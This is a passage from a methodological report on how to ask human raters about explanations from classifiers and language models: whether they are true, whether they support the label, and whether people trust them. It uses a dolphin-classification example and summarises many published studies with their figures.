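| Mammal | Is intelligent | Yes | Yes, irrelevant |
| Mammal | Breathes with gills | No | Yes, wrong |
| Fish | Is intelligent | Yes | Yes, irrelevant and the label is wrong |
| Fish | Breathes with gills | No | Yes, wrong and so is the label |
| Fish | Lives in the sea and has fins | Yes | Yes, the label is wrong |

The evaluator would receive only five "yes" answers, without the reasons in the last column. Those answers would cover an irrelevant truth, a falsehood and a good argument for a wrong label. The answer is the same for "is intelligent" and "breathes with gills" when the label is "mammal", and for all three explanations when the label is "fish". The question may still suit someone who wants to know how often explanations could mislead a user, which was closer to Kunz and Kuhlmann's aim. But a developer who wanted to fix the system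 would not know whether to work on its facts, its relevance or its labels.

The 2022 instructions by Kunz and colleagues use the phrase "factually and logically correct", which has a milder form of the same problem because a rater could accept an explanation's facts but reject its logic.

### Highlighted words and regions

Raters can judge whether a highlight is true only after someone turns it into a sentence, so the result depends on the wording. For text, the most literal wording, such as "The review contains the words 'extraordinarily horrendous'", is useless because it is always true. The classifier can highlight only what is in the review, so every highlight would score 100%, even one on a punctuation mark.

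With images, whoever words the claims adds something that the classifier did not supply. Suppose the highlighted region covers a fin and some of the water around it. One evaluator might write "The picture shows a fin" and another "The picture shows a fin above the waves". If the animal is under water, raters will accept the first and reject the second, although the classifier's output is the same. The evaluator should therefore report who worded the claims, and ideally have two people word them independently. With a stronger wording, such as "The fin shows that this is a fish", raters would be judging support instead of validity.

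Researchers often avoid the problem by comparing the classifier's highlights with those that people choose. Kunz and colleagues mention F-scores as a standard measure of this overlap. If the classifier marks four words, a person marks five, and three are the same, the F1 score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67. The score measures plausibility, since it depends on how well a highlight matches human choices, and a high score does not make the highlight true.

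### How well raters notice false statements

False statements in fluent text are easy to miss. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 adults in the United States to rate the accuracy of answers to general-knowledge questions from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). They had used three language models in August 2024 to write a true, a slightly false and a very false answer to each question. Each participant rated nine answers. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three search results for each question, and a third searched the web themselves.

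| | True answers | Slightly false answers | Very false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results on the screen | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated even very false answers at the middle of the scale, and rated slightly false ones only 0.32 points below true ones. When they searched for themselves, that gap grew to 0.74. They also rated true answers higher, which did not happen with ready-made results. But slightly false answers still averaged 3.42, closer to "accurate" than "inaccurate", although about nine in ten search results contained a correct answer. Participants who enjoyed analytical thinking were better at marking down very false answers, but not slightly false ones.

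*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by asking 599 people to judge answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, some of which the researchers had deliberately made false. People still rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, though those with a strong wish for definite answers were worse at telling them apart. Participants were also more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal to answer, even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate, so asking about satisfaction cannot replace asking about truth.

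*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), which tested explanations of how an artificial agent behaves, had a less encouraging result. It found no significant relation between whether an explanation contained invented information and whether participants thought it did. The researchers concluded that people could not detect invented information, but their estimate is too imprecise to show that. The odds that participants suspected invented information were 1.6 times as high when it was present, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10, which is consistent with anything from no ability to detect it to a good one.

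People's accounts of how they spot errors suggest why they miss subtle ones. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the participants who had come across false output from language models named poor content quality as the main sign. A well-written falsehood lacks this sign, and participants could describe only the errors they had noticed. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a review of model-written feedback on statistics exams, predicts that students will notice when the feedback rejects an obviously right answer, but not when it confidently misdescribes a statistical concept. This prediction was not tested on students.

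Specialists also miss errors. One answer in the study by Kunz and Kuhlmann contained a search pattern for words with three consonants and one vowel, with an explanation that it would match "milk", "help" and "desk". The pattern matches none of them, because it requires the vowel to come last. Only one of the three raters noticed, though the other two agreed once someone pointed it out. A rater given "this pattern matches 'milk'" as a separate claim could have tested it in a few seconds.

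An evaluator who wants to know whether the statements are true should let raters search and have them record what they found, but one who wants to know whether an ordinary reader would notice a falsehood should forbid searching. The instructions should also cover the use of chatbots, since the model that wrote a statement may repeat its mistake when asked to check it. In the 2025 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people who searched or saw search results had a lower opinion of the model afterwards (about 3.3 out of 5, against 3.55), so searching can also affect the answers to a later question about trust.

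In either case, the evaluator can mix in statements already known to be true or false and calculate raters' sensitivity and acceptance bias, as for labels. If raters accept 80% of the false ones, then their rating 90% of the system's explanations as "true" is weak evidence that those explanations are correct.

### Whether truer explanations are more useful

*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, a paper from the 2022 BlackboxNLP workshop, seems to suggest that an explanation's truth makes no difference to its usefulness. Kunz and colleagues compared explanations from two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One version learned only to write explanations, and the other also learned to predict the label. A separate classifier, based on the language model BERT, then judged a possible answer, given the question and the explanation.

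The paper uses "correctness" for what this report calls validity, and "validity" to mean that the explanation gives a convincing path to the label. For both ratings, three of the paper's four authors answered yes-or-no questions about 200 examples from each of two datasets, one of common-sense questions and one of natural language inference. The usefulness score is the BERT classifier's accuracy after training on generated explanations, and involves no human ratings.

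| | Explanation-only model | Explanation-and-label model |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense: factually correct | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| Common sense: convincing path to the label | 28.5% | 10.7% |
| Common sense: classifier accuracy | 46.0% | 46.8% |
| Inference: factually correct | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| Inference: convincing path to the label | 67.0% | 68.8% |
| Inference: classifier accuracy | 86.6% | 86.3% |

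On the common-sense questions, raters clearly preferred the explanation-only model, but its explanations did not help the classifier more. On inference, the ratings slightly favoured the other model, and accuracy again barely differed. The finding that preferred explanations do not help the classifier more therefore rests mainly on the common-sense dataset, where raters hardly agreed about factual correctness. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.19 for one model's explanations and 0.15 for the other's. Many of the statements, such as "Alien is not a person", were hard to call true or false.

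Kunz and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that false statements sometimes gave the classifier useful hints. One question concerned how an archaeologist felt on seeing fake artefacts, and the proposed answer was "painful memories". The explanation "A person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person" is false and off topic, but the word "embarrassed" may have helped the classifier reach a better answer.

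A stray word in an explanation can be useful to a program without helping a person understand the label. The comparison is a good reason not to use validity ratings to predict how much an explanation will help another model. It doesn't show whether true explanations help people more than false ones, because nobody in the study used the explanations to make a decision.

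## Asking whether the explanation supports the label

To measure support, researchers have to ask raters whether the statement, if it were true, would be a reason to choose this label rather than another. For the dolphin photograph, the question might read "Suppose this animal breathes with gills. Would that be a reason to call it a fish rather than a mammal?" The word "suppose" lets a rater who knows that dolphins have lungs answer "yes". The words "rather than a mammal" rule out statements like "it has eyes", which fits fish and mammals equally well.

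### Relevance, sufficiency and restatement

Relevance is weaker than support. "Is intelligent" describes the right animal but favours neither label. By majority vote, Brassard and colleagues' raters found 93% of the ACORN explanations related to the question and its answers, and 6% unrelated. They also judged that 11% justified no answer, so at least about 4% must have been related without justifying any answer. One of these was meant to explain why a boy who liked a television show recorded it. It read "The result causes the record shut off", which is on topic but gives no reason for any answer.

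Sufficiency is a stronger requirement than support, because a sufficient explanation settles the label by itself. "Lives in the sea and has fins" supports the label "fish" but isn't sufficient, since whales and dolphins also fit the description. "Feeds its young on milk" is sufficient for "mammal". If the question is whether an explanation "adequately" justifies the label, some raters will judge support and others sufficiency.

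An explanation that only restates the label passes the conditional test. If "This animal is a fish" is true, then the label "fish" is certainly right, but the sentence gives no reason for it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) call such explanations vacuous in *REV*. In their example, the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, the answer is "refrigerator", and the explanation is that mushrooms "can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". No wording of the support question will reliably exclude restatements, so the evaluator needs a second question or a rule against them.

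### Asking directly

The simplest procedure is to show raters the whole item and ask whether the explanation supports the label. *WT5?!*, a 2020 Google paper, introduced a language model trained to give a label and then explain it, and evaluated the explanations this way. It collected five ratings for each of 100 examples per dataset, and an explanation passed if at least three of the five raters approved it. Raters saw the examples in batches of ten with a check question. If a rater failed the check or skipped a question, the whole batch was discarded and rated again.

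The researchers describe this as one procedure, but their forms put a different question to raters for each task:

| Task | Question on the form | Dataset's own explanations | Model's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | "Does the given explanation explain the relationship between the two sentences?" | 78% | 90% |
| Common-sense questions | "Does the explanation adequately explain the answer to the question?" | 16% | 30% |
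| Film reviews | "Does the explanation support the label?" | 99% | 94% |
| Reading comprehension | "Does the explanation make sense?" | 51% | 50% |

Only the film-review form used the word "support", so comparisons between rows mean little. Comparisons within a row are more reliable, though with 100 examples a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The very low scores for common-sense questions are probably due more to the dataset than to the raters. For example, the dataset's explanation of why flowers look good on a table was "Table Components BootstrapVue", apparently text from a web page about software.

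For natural language inference, the form also included a question about whether the explanation was "simply a restatement of the sentence". This question is a sensible addition, but the published results give only one human score per task, with no separate figure for restatements.

A "no" to the direct question is hard to interpret. The model got 82.7% of the common-sense questions right, so about one explanation in six was probably for a wrong answer. A rater who said "no" to one of those may have objected to the answer, to a false statement in the explanation or to the link between the two. Evaluators sometimes tell raters to assume that the label is correct. The film-review instructions, which dealt with a related problem, are clumsily worded but seem to mean that raters should accept a positive phrase as support for "positive" even if the review as a whole is negative.

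The direct question also can't detect missing evidence when the explanation is a highlight. Raters of the film reviews and reading passages saw one highlighted phrase at a time, so they could reject a bad phrase but not report that the model had missed a better one.

### Asking which label the explanation justifies

The evaluator can instead hide the predicted label, show the possible labels and ask, in ACORN's wording, "Which answer does it justify?", with "none" as an option. The evaluator then compares the rater's choice with the predicted label. If they match, the explanation supports the label. If the rater chose another label, the explanation counts against the prediction, and if the rater chose "none", it supports none of the labels.

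Raters agree readily on this question. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for the ACORN support question, the highest of the eight criteria, compared with 0.40 for whether the stated facts were true. This may be partly because many of the explanations state the answer they argue for.

The ratings show that raters can judge whether an explanation supports an answer separately from whether it is true. One question asked why a woman awakened, and offered "She took sleeping pills" and "Her husband was snoring" as answers. The explanation claimed that "taking sleeping pills is a direct cause of awakening". Raters marked this as false but also as justifying the sleeping pills answer. They also recognised support when an explanation ruled out the alternative. For another question, the explanation said that water kept in the fridge would not need refilling, and raters took this as a reason for the other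 answer, that the writer had drunk it all.

The wording has a weakness when there are more than two labels. If "bird" is an option for the dolphin, "breathes air through lungs" fits both "bird" and "mammal", but the rater can pick only one. A "more than one" option would let raters report that the explanation narrows the choice without settling it. Even with the label hidden, a rater who recognises the dolphin in the input may choose "mammal" because it is right, whatever the explanation says.

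### Guessing the label from the evidence alone

To prevent this, the evaluator can hide the input as well. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) showed people only the three words or phrases that an explanation method had picked out of a text. Participants guessed the text's class and said whether they were confident. The method scored 1 for a confident guess that matched the classifier's label and 0.5 for an unconfident match. It scored −1 for a confident mismatch, −0.5 for an unconfident one, and 0 for "no preference".

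The researchers tested nine methods on product reviews (positive or negative) and on abstracts of scientific papers (computer science, mathematics or physics). They used 100 texts of each kind. The classifier had labelled all of them with more than 90% confidence, but half of the labels were wrong. Three online workers judged each set of evidence from the reviews, and one graduate or postgraduate student judged each set from the abstracts. The table gives the average scores for four of the methods.

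| Method | Reviews, right label | Reviews, wrong label | Abstracts, right label | Abstracts, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, which alters the text to see which words matter | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, which measures the influence of each phrase | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| DeepLIFT, which traces the label back through the network to phrases | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
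| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

When the classifier's label is wrong, a method scores higher if its explanation leads people to the same mistake and lower if the evidence points them to the true class. LIME's explanations supported wrong labels nearly as well as right ones.

The random phrases are an important comparison because three random phrases from a physics abstract often reveal its subject, so a score of 0.3 on the abstracts is not impressive. Scores also depend on the number of classes, since confident blind guesses average 0 with two classes and −0.33 with three.

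This procedure makes raters assume that the explanation is true, since they have no input to check it against. But taking evidence out of context can change its meaning. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a reviewer who complained that a product's handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". Grad-CAM-Text picked out "comfortably in my hand" as evidence that the review was positive. Anyone who saw only those words would agree, but a rater who had the whole review would see that they count against the label.

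The procedure also gives the highest score to explanations that only restate the label. This hardly matters for highlighted phrases, but a written explanation that says "this is a fish" will always lead to the correct guess.

### Asking about support, then about added information

Chen and colleagues used a two-step form to address explanations that only restate the question and answer. Raters saw a common-sense question, an answer and an explanation, and said whether the explanation justified the answer. Only those who said "yes" then rated how much information it added to the question and answer, from none (0) to enough (3). Three people rated each explanation. An explanation scored −1 if most of its raters said it did not justify the answer. Otherwise, its score was the average of the information ratings.

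The researchers used the form to compare four sources of explanations for 230 questions. People's explanations of the correct answers scored highest, followed by those from a model that had been given the correct answer, a model that chose an answer and explained it, and a model that wrote its explanation before choosing. That order is plausible because the researchers had forced the last model to pick from the listed answers, which weakened the connection between its explanation and its answer.

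The form catches restatements, which get a "yes" followed by 0, but its instructions are less careful about relevance. They define "supports the label" as describing "something related to the answer", so a rater who followed them literally would accept a relevant remark that gave no reason. They also tell raters to ignore wrong answers and logical mistakes. Ignoring a wrong answer is right for a support question, but a logical mistake may be what breaks the link between the explanation and the label.

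Averaging the scores loses information. A mean of 1 could come from explanations that all add a little, or from a set in which half are excellent and half don't support the label. It is better to report the share of explanations that support the label, and then how much information those explanations add.

The second step seems to measure something raters care about. Brassard and colleagues trained a program to predict ACORN's overall star ratings from the other ratings. The rating for new information accounted for 58% of the program's predictive power, while the rating for whether the explanation justified the given answer accounted for only 2%. Support may have counted for so little because most of the explanations supported their answers.

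### The dolphin explanations in all four procedures

The table shows how careful raters might respond to the four dolphin explanations and a restatement. Where the result depends on the predicted label, the cell gives both results.

| Explanation | Direct question | Which label does it justify? | Guess from the evidence alone | Support, then information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathes air through lungs | Mammal: yes. Fish: no | Mammal | Mammal: 1. Fish: −1 | Mammal: 3. Fish: −1 |
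| Is intelligent | No for both | None | 0 for both | −1 for both |
| Lives in the sea and has fins | Mammal: no. Fish: yes | Fish | Mammal: −0.5. Fish: 0.5 | Mammal: −1. Fish: 2 |
| Breathes with gills | Mammal: no. Fish: yes | Fish | Mammal: −1. Fish: 1 | Mammal: −1. Fish: 3 |
| "This animal is a fish" | Mammal: no. Fish: depends on the rater | Fish | Mammal: −1. Fish: 1 | Mammal: −1. Fish: 0 |

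Like the direct question, the two-step form gives "is intelligent" and "lives in the sea and has fins" the same score when the label is "mammal". Asking which label the explanation justifies avoids this problem and requires fewer ratings, because one rating of each explanation covers both possible labels.

Ratings of "breathes with gills" are the most likely to differ in practice between raters who can see the dolphin and raters who see only the words. Only those who see the dolphin have to set aside what they know about it, and some won't.

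No single procedure handles every row well. A reasonable combination is to hide the predicted label and ask raters which label the explanation justifies, then reveal the label and ask how much the explanation adds to it.

### Easy and hard examples

How often explanations support a label depends on how difficult the examples are. In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (2022), Saha, Hase and colleagues used sentences with a blank and two possible answers. In one, a bookcase would not go through a door because the blank "was not narrow enough", and the options were "door" and "bookcase". They classed a sentence as easy or hard by how confidently a separate model had learned its answer in training. People and GPT-3 both explained the correct answers with general rules about X and Y. The rules could not name either option, so an explanation could not just restate the answer.

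To judge supportiveness, raters replaced X and Y with the two answers and considered whether the rule explained the correct answer. For the bookcase, GPT-3 wrote "If X is not narrow enough, then Y can't get through." With the answers substituted, the door is what can't get through the bookcase, so the rule fails.

Three raters compared each human rule with the GPT-3 rule for the same sentence. On easy sentences, the two were about equally supportive. On hard ones, the human rule won more than 46% of the comparisons, 40 percentage points more than GPT-3's. GPT-3's rules were just as grammatical as the human ones on hard sentences, so their fluency did not reveal the lack of support. Newer models would presumably do much better, but an evaluation that uses only easy examples can still miss this kind of failure.

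The raters found the hard sentences more difficult too. Krippendorff's alpha for supportiveness was 0.51 on the easy sentences and 0.43 on the hard ones, both well below the 0.87 for ACORN's question. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much of that gap is due to the question's wording.

### Rating schemes from 2025 and 2026

The most careful recent scheme comes from law. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case. Two automatic methods extracted the passages behind each prediction, and a legal expert picked passages by hand for comparison. A second expert then judged the three sets of passages for each of ten cases, without seeing the rest of the text.

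The second expert judged whether the passages together supported the finding of a violation. For this question, the guidelines said to ignore any missing information. The expert also judged whether the passages were sufficient, meaning that they contained more or less everything needed to infer a violation. The passages from one method failed both tests in nine cases out of ten, and those from the other in seven. Many were broken fragments such as "stated that, based".

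These figures are rough because they come from ten cases and one judge, but they show that human and automatic measures of sufficiency can differ widely. The method that failed in seven cases had the best automatic sufficiency score, 0.61 compared with 0.25 for random passages. The classifier could often make the same prediction from fragments that meant little to a lawyer.

The full guidelines, which four legal experts refined over twelve pilot cases, also cover individual passages. Any degree of support counts as "support". A rater who answers "unsupport" must say whether the passage is relevant but unsupportive, favours the opposite conclusion, is irrelevant, or is incomplete or contradicts itself. If the rest of the sentence would cancel the impression a passage gives, the rater must mark the passage as unsupportive, as would have happened with "comfortably in my hand". Namazov and colleagues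 found the passage-by-passage ratings too uninformative to use in their analysis, but the list of reasons would suit other evaluations meant to find out why support is missing.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also treats support as a separate property, but measures it automatically, by assessing whether the explanation agrees with the label. Twelve participants ranked three explanations for each of 40 fact-checking claims on other criteria, such as helpfulness, coverage and consistency with the input. Rankings have a further drawback for judging support, because one of the three explanations comes first even if none supports the label.

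In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), at least two people scored each explanation of why a law did or didn't apply to a case. The researchers included only correct predictions because they were evaluating the explanations and had already measured the predictions elsewhere. This avoids having to decide what to do about wrong labels, but it leaves out the cases where users most need to know what the explanations are like.

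### When the label is wrong

Chen and colleagues' automatic score, also called REV, estimates how much an explanation adds in favour of a label beyond restating it. They list as a limitation that an explanation can score highly for supporting a wrong label, and suggest that future measures might penalise such explanations. Their concern is reasonable, since a persuasive explanation for a wrong label can mislead people who rely on it.

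The usual reply is that support measures the link between explanation and label, and that accuracy already measures whether the label is right. Suppose one classifier is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and that 80% of each classifier's explanations support the predicted label, whether that label is right or wrong. If the evaluator counts support only when the label is right, the classifiers score 72% and 48%. The difference comes entirely from the labels, so a developer who tried to close the gap by improving the explanations would waste effort.

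Chen and colleagues found a similar real case. Two older language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, answered 77% and 59% of common-sense questions correctly, but their explanations had similar average REV scores, 0.92 and 0.99. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni add a practical reason for crediting support for wrong labels. A convincing explanation of an error can show developers what misled the classifier and what kind of training examples would correct it.

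The reply is right about what a support rating measures, but it doesn't justify using that rating as an overall score for explanations or pooling the ratings for right and wrong labels. DeepLIFT's phrases from the product reviews scored 0.47 for right labels and about zero for wrong ones, but the overall score of 0.23 looks like weak support throughout. People who saw its evidence for a wrong label had little idea which label it was meant to support, and a user in that position might well doubt the prediction.

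*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a newer model, DeepSeek-R1, using an automatic measure instead of human raters. The model's explanations of wrong labels cited more evidence for competing labels than its explanations of right labels did. If human ratings show the same pattern, low support is a sign that the label may be wrong. To check this, an evaluator has to collect ratings for explanations of both right and wrong labels and report the two groups separately.

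## Asking about trust

A rater may accept that an explanation is true and supports the label but still not want to rely on the classifier. Evaluators usually try to measure this by asking a question such as "Would you trust this system?" Nearly everyone can answer it, but raters may interpret it differently.

### What "would you trust this system?" can mean

Suppose the classifier labels the dolphin "mammal" because it "breathes air through lungs". One rater answers "yes" to the trust question because this label is obviously right, and so judges only one prediction. Another answers "no" because a single photograph is too little evidence about the whole system. A third answers "yes", meaning they would let the classifier sort their holiday photographs, which is a forecast of their own behaviour. More specific wording of the question separates these readings.

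| What the evaluator wants to know | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Trust in one prediction | "Would you use this label without checking it?" |
| Trust in the system for one kind of input | "Would you trust this classifier to label other photographs of sea animals?" |
| Trust in the system overall | "Now that you have seen 40 of its labels, how far do you trust this classifier?" |
| Reliance | Ask the rater to label the photograph, show the prediction, and record the rater's final label |

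Participants in *Minimalistic Explanations* rated how likely they were to trust the classifier to label objects of the same type correctly in future, so this question belongs in the second row.

Asking raters whether they trust a single prediction adds little when they can check the label themselves. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) uses the most common definition of trust in this field. Under that definition, trust is an attitude towards something that may help a person reach a goal, in a situation where the person is uncertain and has something to lose. A rater who can see that a dolphin is not a fish is not uncertain about the label "fish", so asking whether they trust it amounts to asking whether it is correct.

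The definition also implies that the question should state a purpose. Someone might let the classifier sort holiday photographs but not decide how to treat a stranded animal. If the question gives no purpose, each rater will imagine their own.

Studies need to observe reliance because people may wrongly predict their own behaviour. However, reliance is not a direct measure of trust. A person may accept a label because they have no time to check it, or may have reached the same label on their own. Scharowski and colleagues therefore argue that a study that records only behaviour has not measured trust.

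### One question or a questionnaire

Rajagopal and colleagues measured trust with a single question. Fourteen graduate students in computer science compared explanations from three methods for 50 excerpts from film reviews and rated how much trust each explanation instilled. The new method, SelfExplain, had the highest mean score. The students also found its explanations more understandable and thought they justified the predictions better. They may have treated "trust" as another word for "good explanation", and we can't tell from one question whether they did.

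A single question about trust is short enough to ask after every prediction, but few raters would complete a twelve-item questionnaire 50 times. Questionnaires suit judgements of the whole system, which an evaluator needs to collect only once or twice.

Some questionnaires about explanations measure qualities other than trust. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Hoffman and colleagues, offers a checklist for researchers who did not build the system to judge whether an explanation is good in itself. It also offers a satisfaction scale for users, with statements such as "This explanation of how the machine learner works seems complete." A user could be fully satisfied with the explanation that a classifier labeled an image "fish" because it detected fins, and trust the classifier less as a result.

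*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) combined the eight-item satisfaction scale with an eleven-item trust scale (six items for trust and five for distrust). A technical error removed one trust item, "The explanation provides security." This item had been reworded to refer to the explanation, although the evaluator may want to know about the system. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications reword the trust questionnaires they borrow, and warn that any change may alter what a questionnaire measures.

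### What tests of a trust scale have found

Scharowski and colleagues tested the Trust between People and Automation scale, the questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has seven positive statements, such as "I am confident in the system", and five negative ones. People rate each statement from 1 to 7. Many researchers reverse the scores of the negative statements and average all twelve to get one trust score.

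For the test, 1,485 people each watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one of which worked well while the other failed. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. The scale easily separated good systems from bad ones. Mean trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, while mean distrust was 2.31 and 4.81.

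People also answered consistently within each group of statements. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to a questionnaire's items correlate with each other, was 0.94 for the trust statements and 0.88 for the distrust statements. It is not the same as Krippendorff's alpha. A high value does not guarantee that the items measure trust, because twelve ways of asking whether someone likes chatbots could score just as high.

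The answers fit a single trust score poorly. If trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation between the two sets of answers should have been close to −1. It was about −0.95 in the original study but −0.70 here. A statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a one-factor model, though it still missed one of the researchers' own targets for a good fit. The researchers recommend reporting separate averages for trust and distrust.

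Separate scores for trust and distrust can distinguish people whom a single score would group together. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have low trust and low distrust, while someone who has caught one inventing references may have low trust and high distrust. More information might help the first person, but the second needs the chatbot to stop inventing references.

However, the two factors may come partly from the wording. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, which alone can make those statements form a separate factor. Their other evidence is that trust was more closely related to positive emotions, and distrust to negative ones, but the same pattern could appear if some people choose higher numbers than others on every question. Reporting two scores is sensible either way, since an evaluator can combine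 them later.

### Stated trust compared with behaviour

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured both in the same people. Participants marked 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then judged the same tweets again, presented as "very similar" ones, with a classifier's label on each. Some saw truthful explanations, which highlighted the four words that mattered most to the classifier. Others saw four random words highlighted, or no explanation. The three classifiers were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time.

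Stated trust was the average score, from 1 to 5, on a 19-item questionnaire. To measure reliance, the researchers took the cases where a person's first answer was right and the classifier's was wrong, and calculated how often the person switched to the classifier's answer.

| Classifier accuracy | Explanation | Stated trust | Followed into an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Truthful | 2.7 | 36% |
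| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Truthful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Truthful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

With the most accurate classifier, people reported the same trust whether the explanations were truthful or random, but they followed the classifier's errors about twice as often when the explanations were truthful. People who saw no explanation reported the most trust and followed the classifier's errors least often. With the 76% accurate classifier, random explanations lowered reported trust but made almost no difference to how often people followed errors.

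The figures for behaviour rest on few observations. Each of the nine groups had about 32 people, and the most accurate classifier gave each person only about one chance to follow an error, so the difference between 36% and 17% comes from roughly six people. Papenmeier and colleagues call these results ambiguous and say the measure needs further testing. The questionnaire also has a weakness, because its average includes people's general tendency to trust and their familiarity with automated systems, which a few highlighted words are unlikely to change.

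Stated trust followed accuracy. No version of a less accurate classifier received a higher trust score than any version of a more accurate one. Ford, Kenny and Keane found a similar link in their digit studies.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested faulty explanations on a larger scale. Their 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs, a task with a numerical answer instead of a label. Some saw a good model's guess with a heat-map of the pixels that had influenced it. Others saw the same model's guess with either a heat-map from a different model, which had learned to use the background, or a random one that avoided the face.

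Chu and colleagues defined trust as the distance between the participant's guess and the model's, so they measured behaviour. Neither kind of faulty heat-map increased this distance significantly, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Random heat-maps could have increased the distance by up to about a year and a half compared with no explanation, and the researchers put effects of this size at 30–40% of the average distance. The measure also counts agreement as trust even when a participant would have guessed the same age without help.

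In this experiment, people's average error was 10.0 years when they guessed alone and 8.4 years when they saw the model's guess, so it could be reasonable to ignore a bad heat-map and still give the guess some weight. One participant thought the model had recognised the face badly but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right. More worryingly, people rated the random heat-maps 4.71 out of 7 for being easy to understand and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the genuine ones.

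### Trust in wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) reports 19 small studies of image explanations, with 950 participants in total. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, but not the name of the predicted species. They said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The researchers describe the results as being about trust, but in this report's terms the participants were judging label correctness.

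The table gives the results for four types of explanation. The last column applies the formula for sensitivity to the pooled percentages.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, a heat-map of influential regions | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet, a heat-map of evidence from small patches | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet, matches with patches of training images | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
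| ProtoTree, a decision tree built from such patches | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every type of explanation. Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even when the prediction is wrong. Their design cannot quite show this, because nobody judged the predictions without an explanation, and some people may believe a classifier unless they have a reason not to. A group without explanations would have had nothing to judge, since the species names were hidden. The results show that these explanations gave people little help in spotting errors.

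The ratings in *Minimalistic Explanations* seem to contradict this, since trust fell from 3.89 to 2.17 when the explained label was wrong. But the researchers had marked the wrong labels before asking about trust, and had put the original photograph beside the explanation, so participants did not have to detect the mistakes themselves. Their ratings show that people reasonably trust a classifier less after learning that it has made a mistake. They do not show whether the explanation would have revealed the mistake.

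Only 15 of the 20 participants in that pilot returned the questionnaire. The researchers describe their notion of trust as very abstract, and suggest that a later study should reward people for relying on the system when it is right. In their summary, they wrongly state that explanations made by people received 79% higher trust ratings than those made by an algorithm. The reported means of 3.83 and 2.99 differ by only 28%, and the 79% figure matches the difference between right and wrong labels.

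### Appropriate trust

Explanations should increase trust only where it is justified (*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, 2021). Trust is appropriate when people trust correct predictions more than wrong ones and accurate systems more than inaccurate ones.

Suppose 80% of a classifier's labels are correct, and an evaluator tests two styles of explanation by asking people to rate their trust in each label from 1 to 5.

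| | Trust in right labels | Trust in wrong labels | Difference | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.16 |
| Style B | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.62 |

Style A has the higher overall mean, but people who see it trust wrong labels almost as much as right ones. Style B gives people better warning of wrong labels. The difference between mean trust in right and wrong labels doesn't show whether the overall level of trust is right, since someone who rates their trust at 5 for right labels and 4 for wrong ones might still accept both. The evaluator therefore has to report both means as well as the difference.

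An evaluation that includes only right answers cannot measure how trust differs between right and wrong answers. *What if you said that differently?* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared five formats for a language model's reasoning about a text. People reported more trust when the reasoning quoted the text and went into depth. But they rated trust only for correct answers, so the same formats might have increased trust in wrong answers just as much.

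People may give up accuracy for explanations that hardly help them. Kim, Meister and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to the one with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

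### When the more trusted explanation is worse

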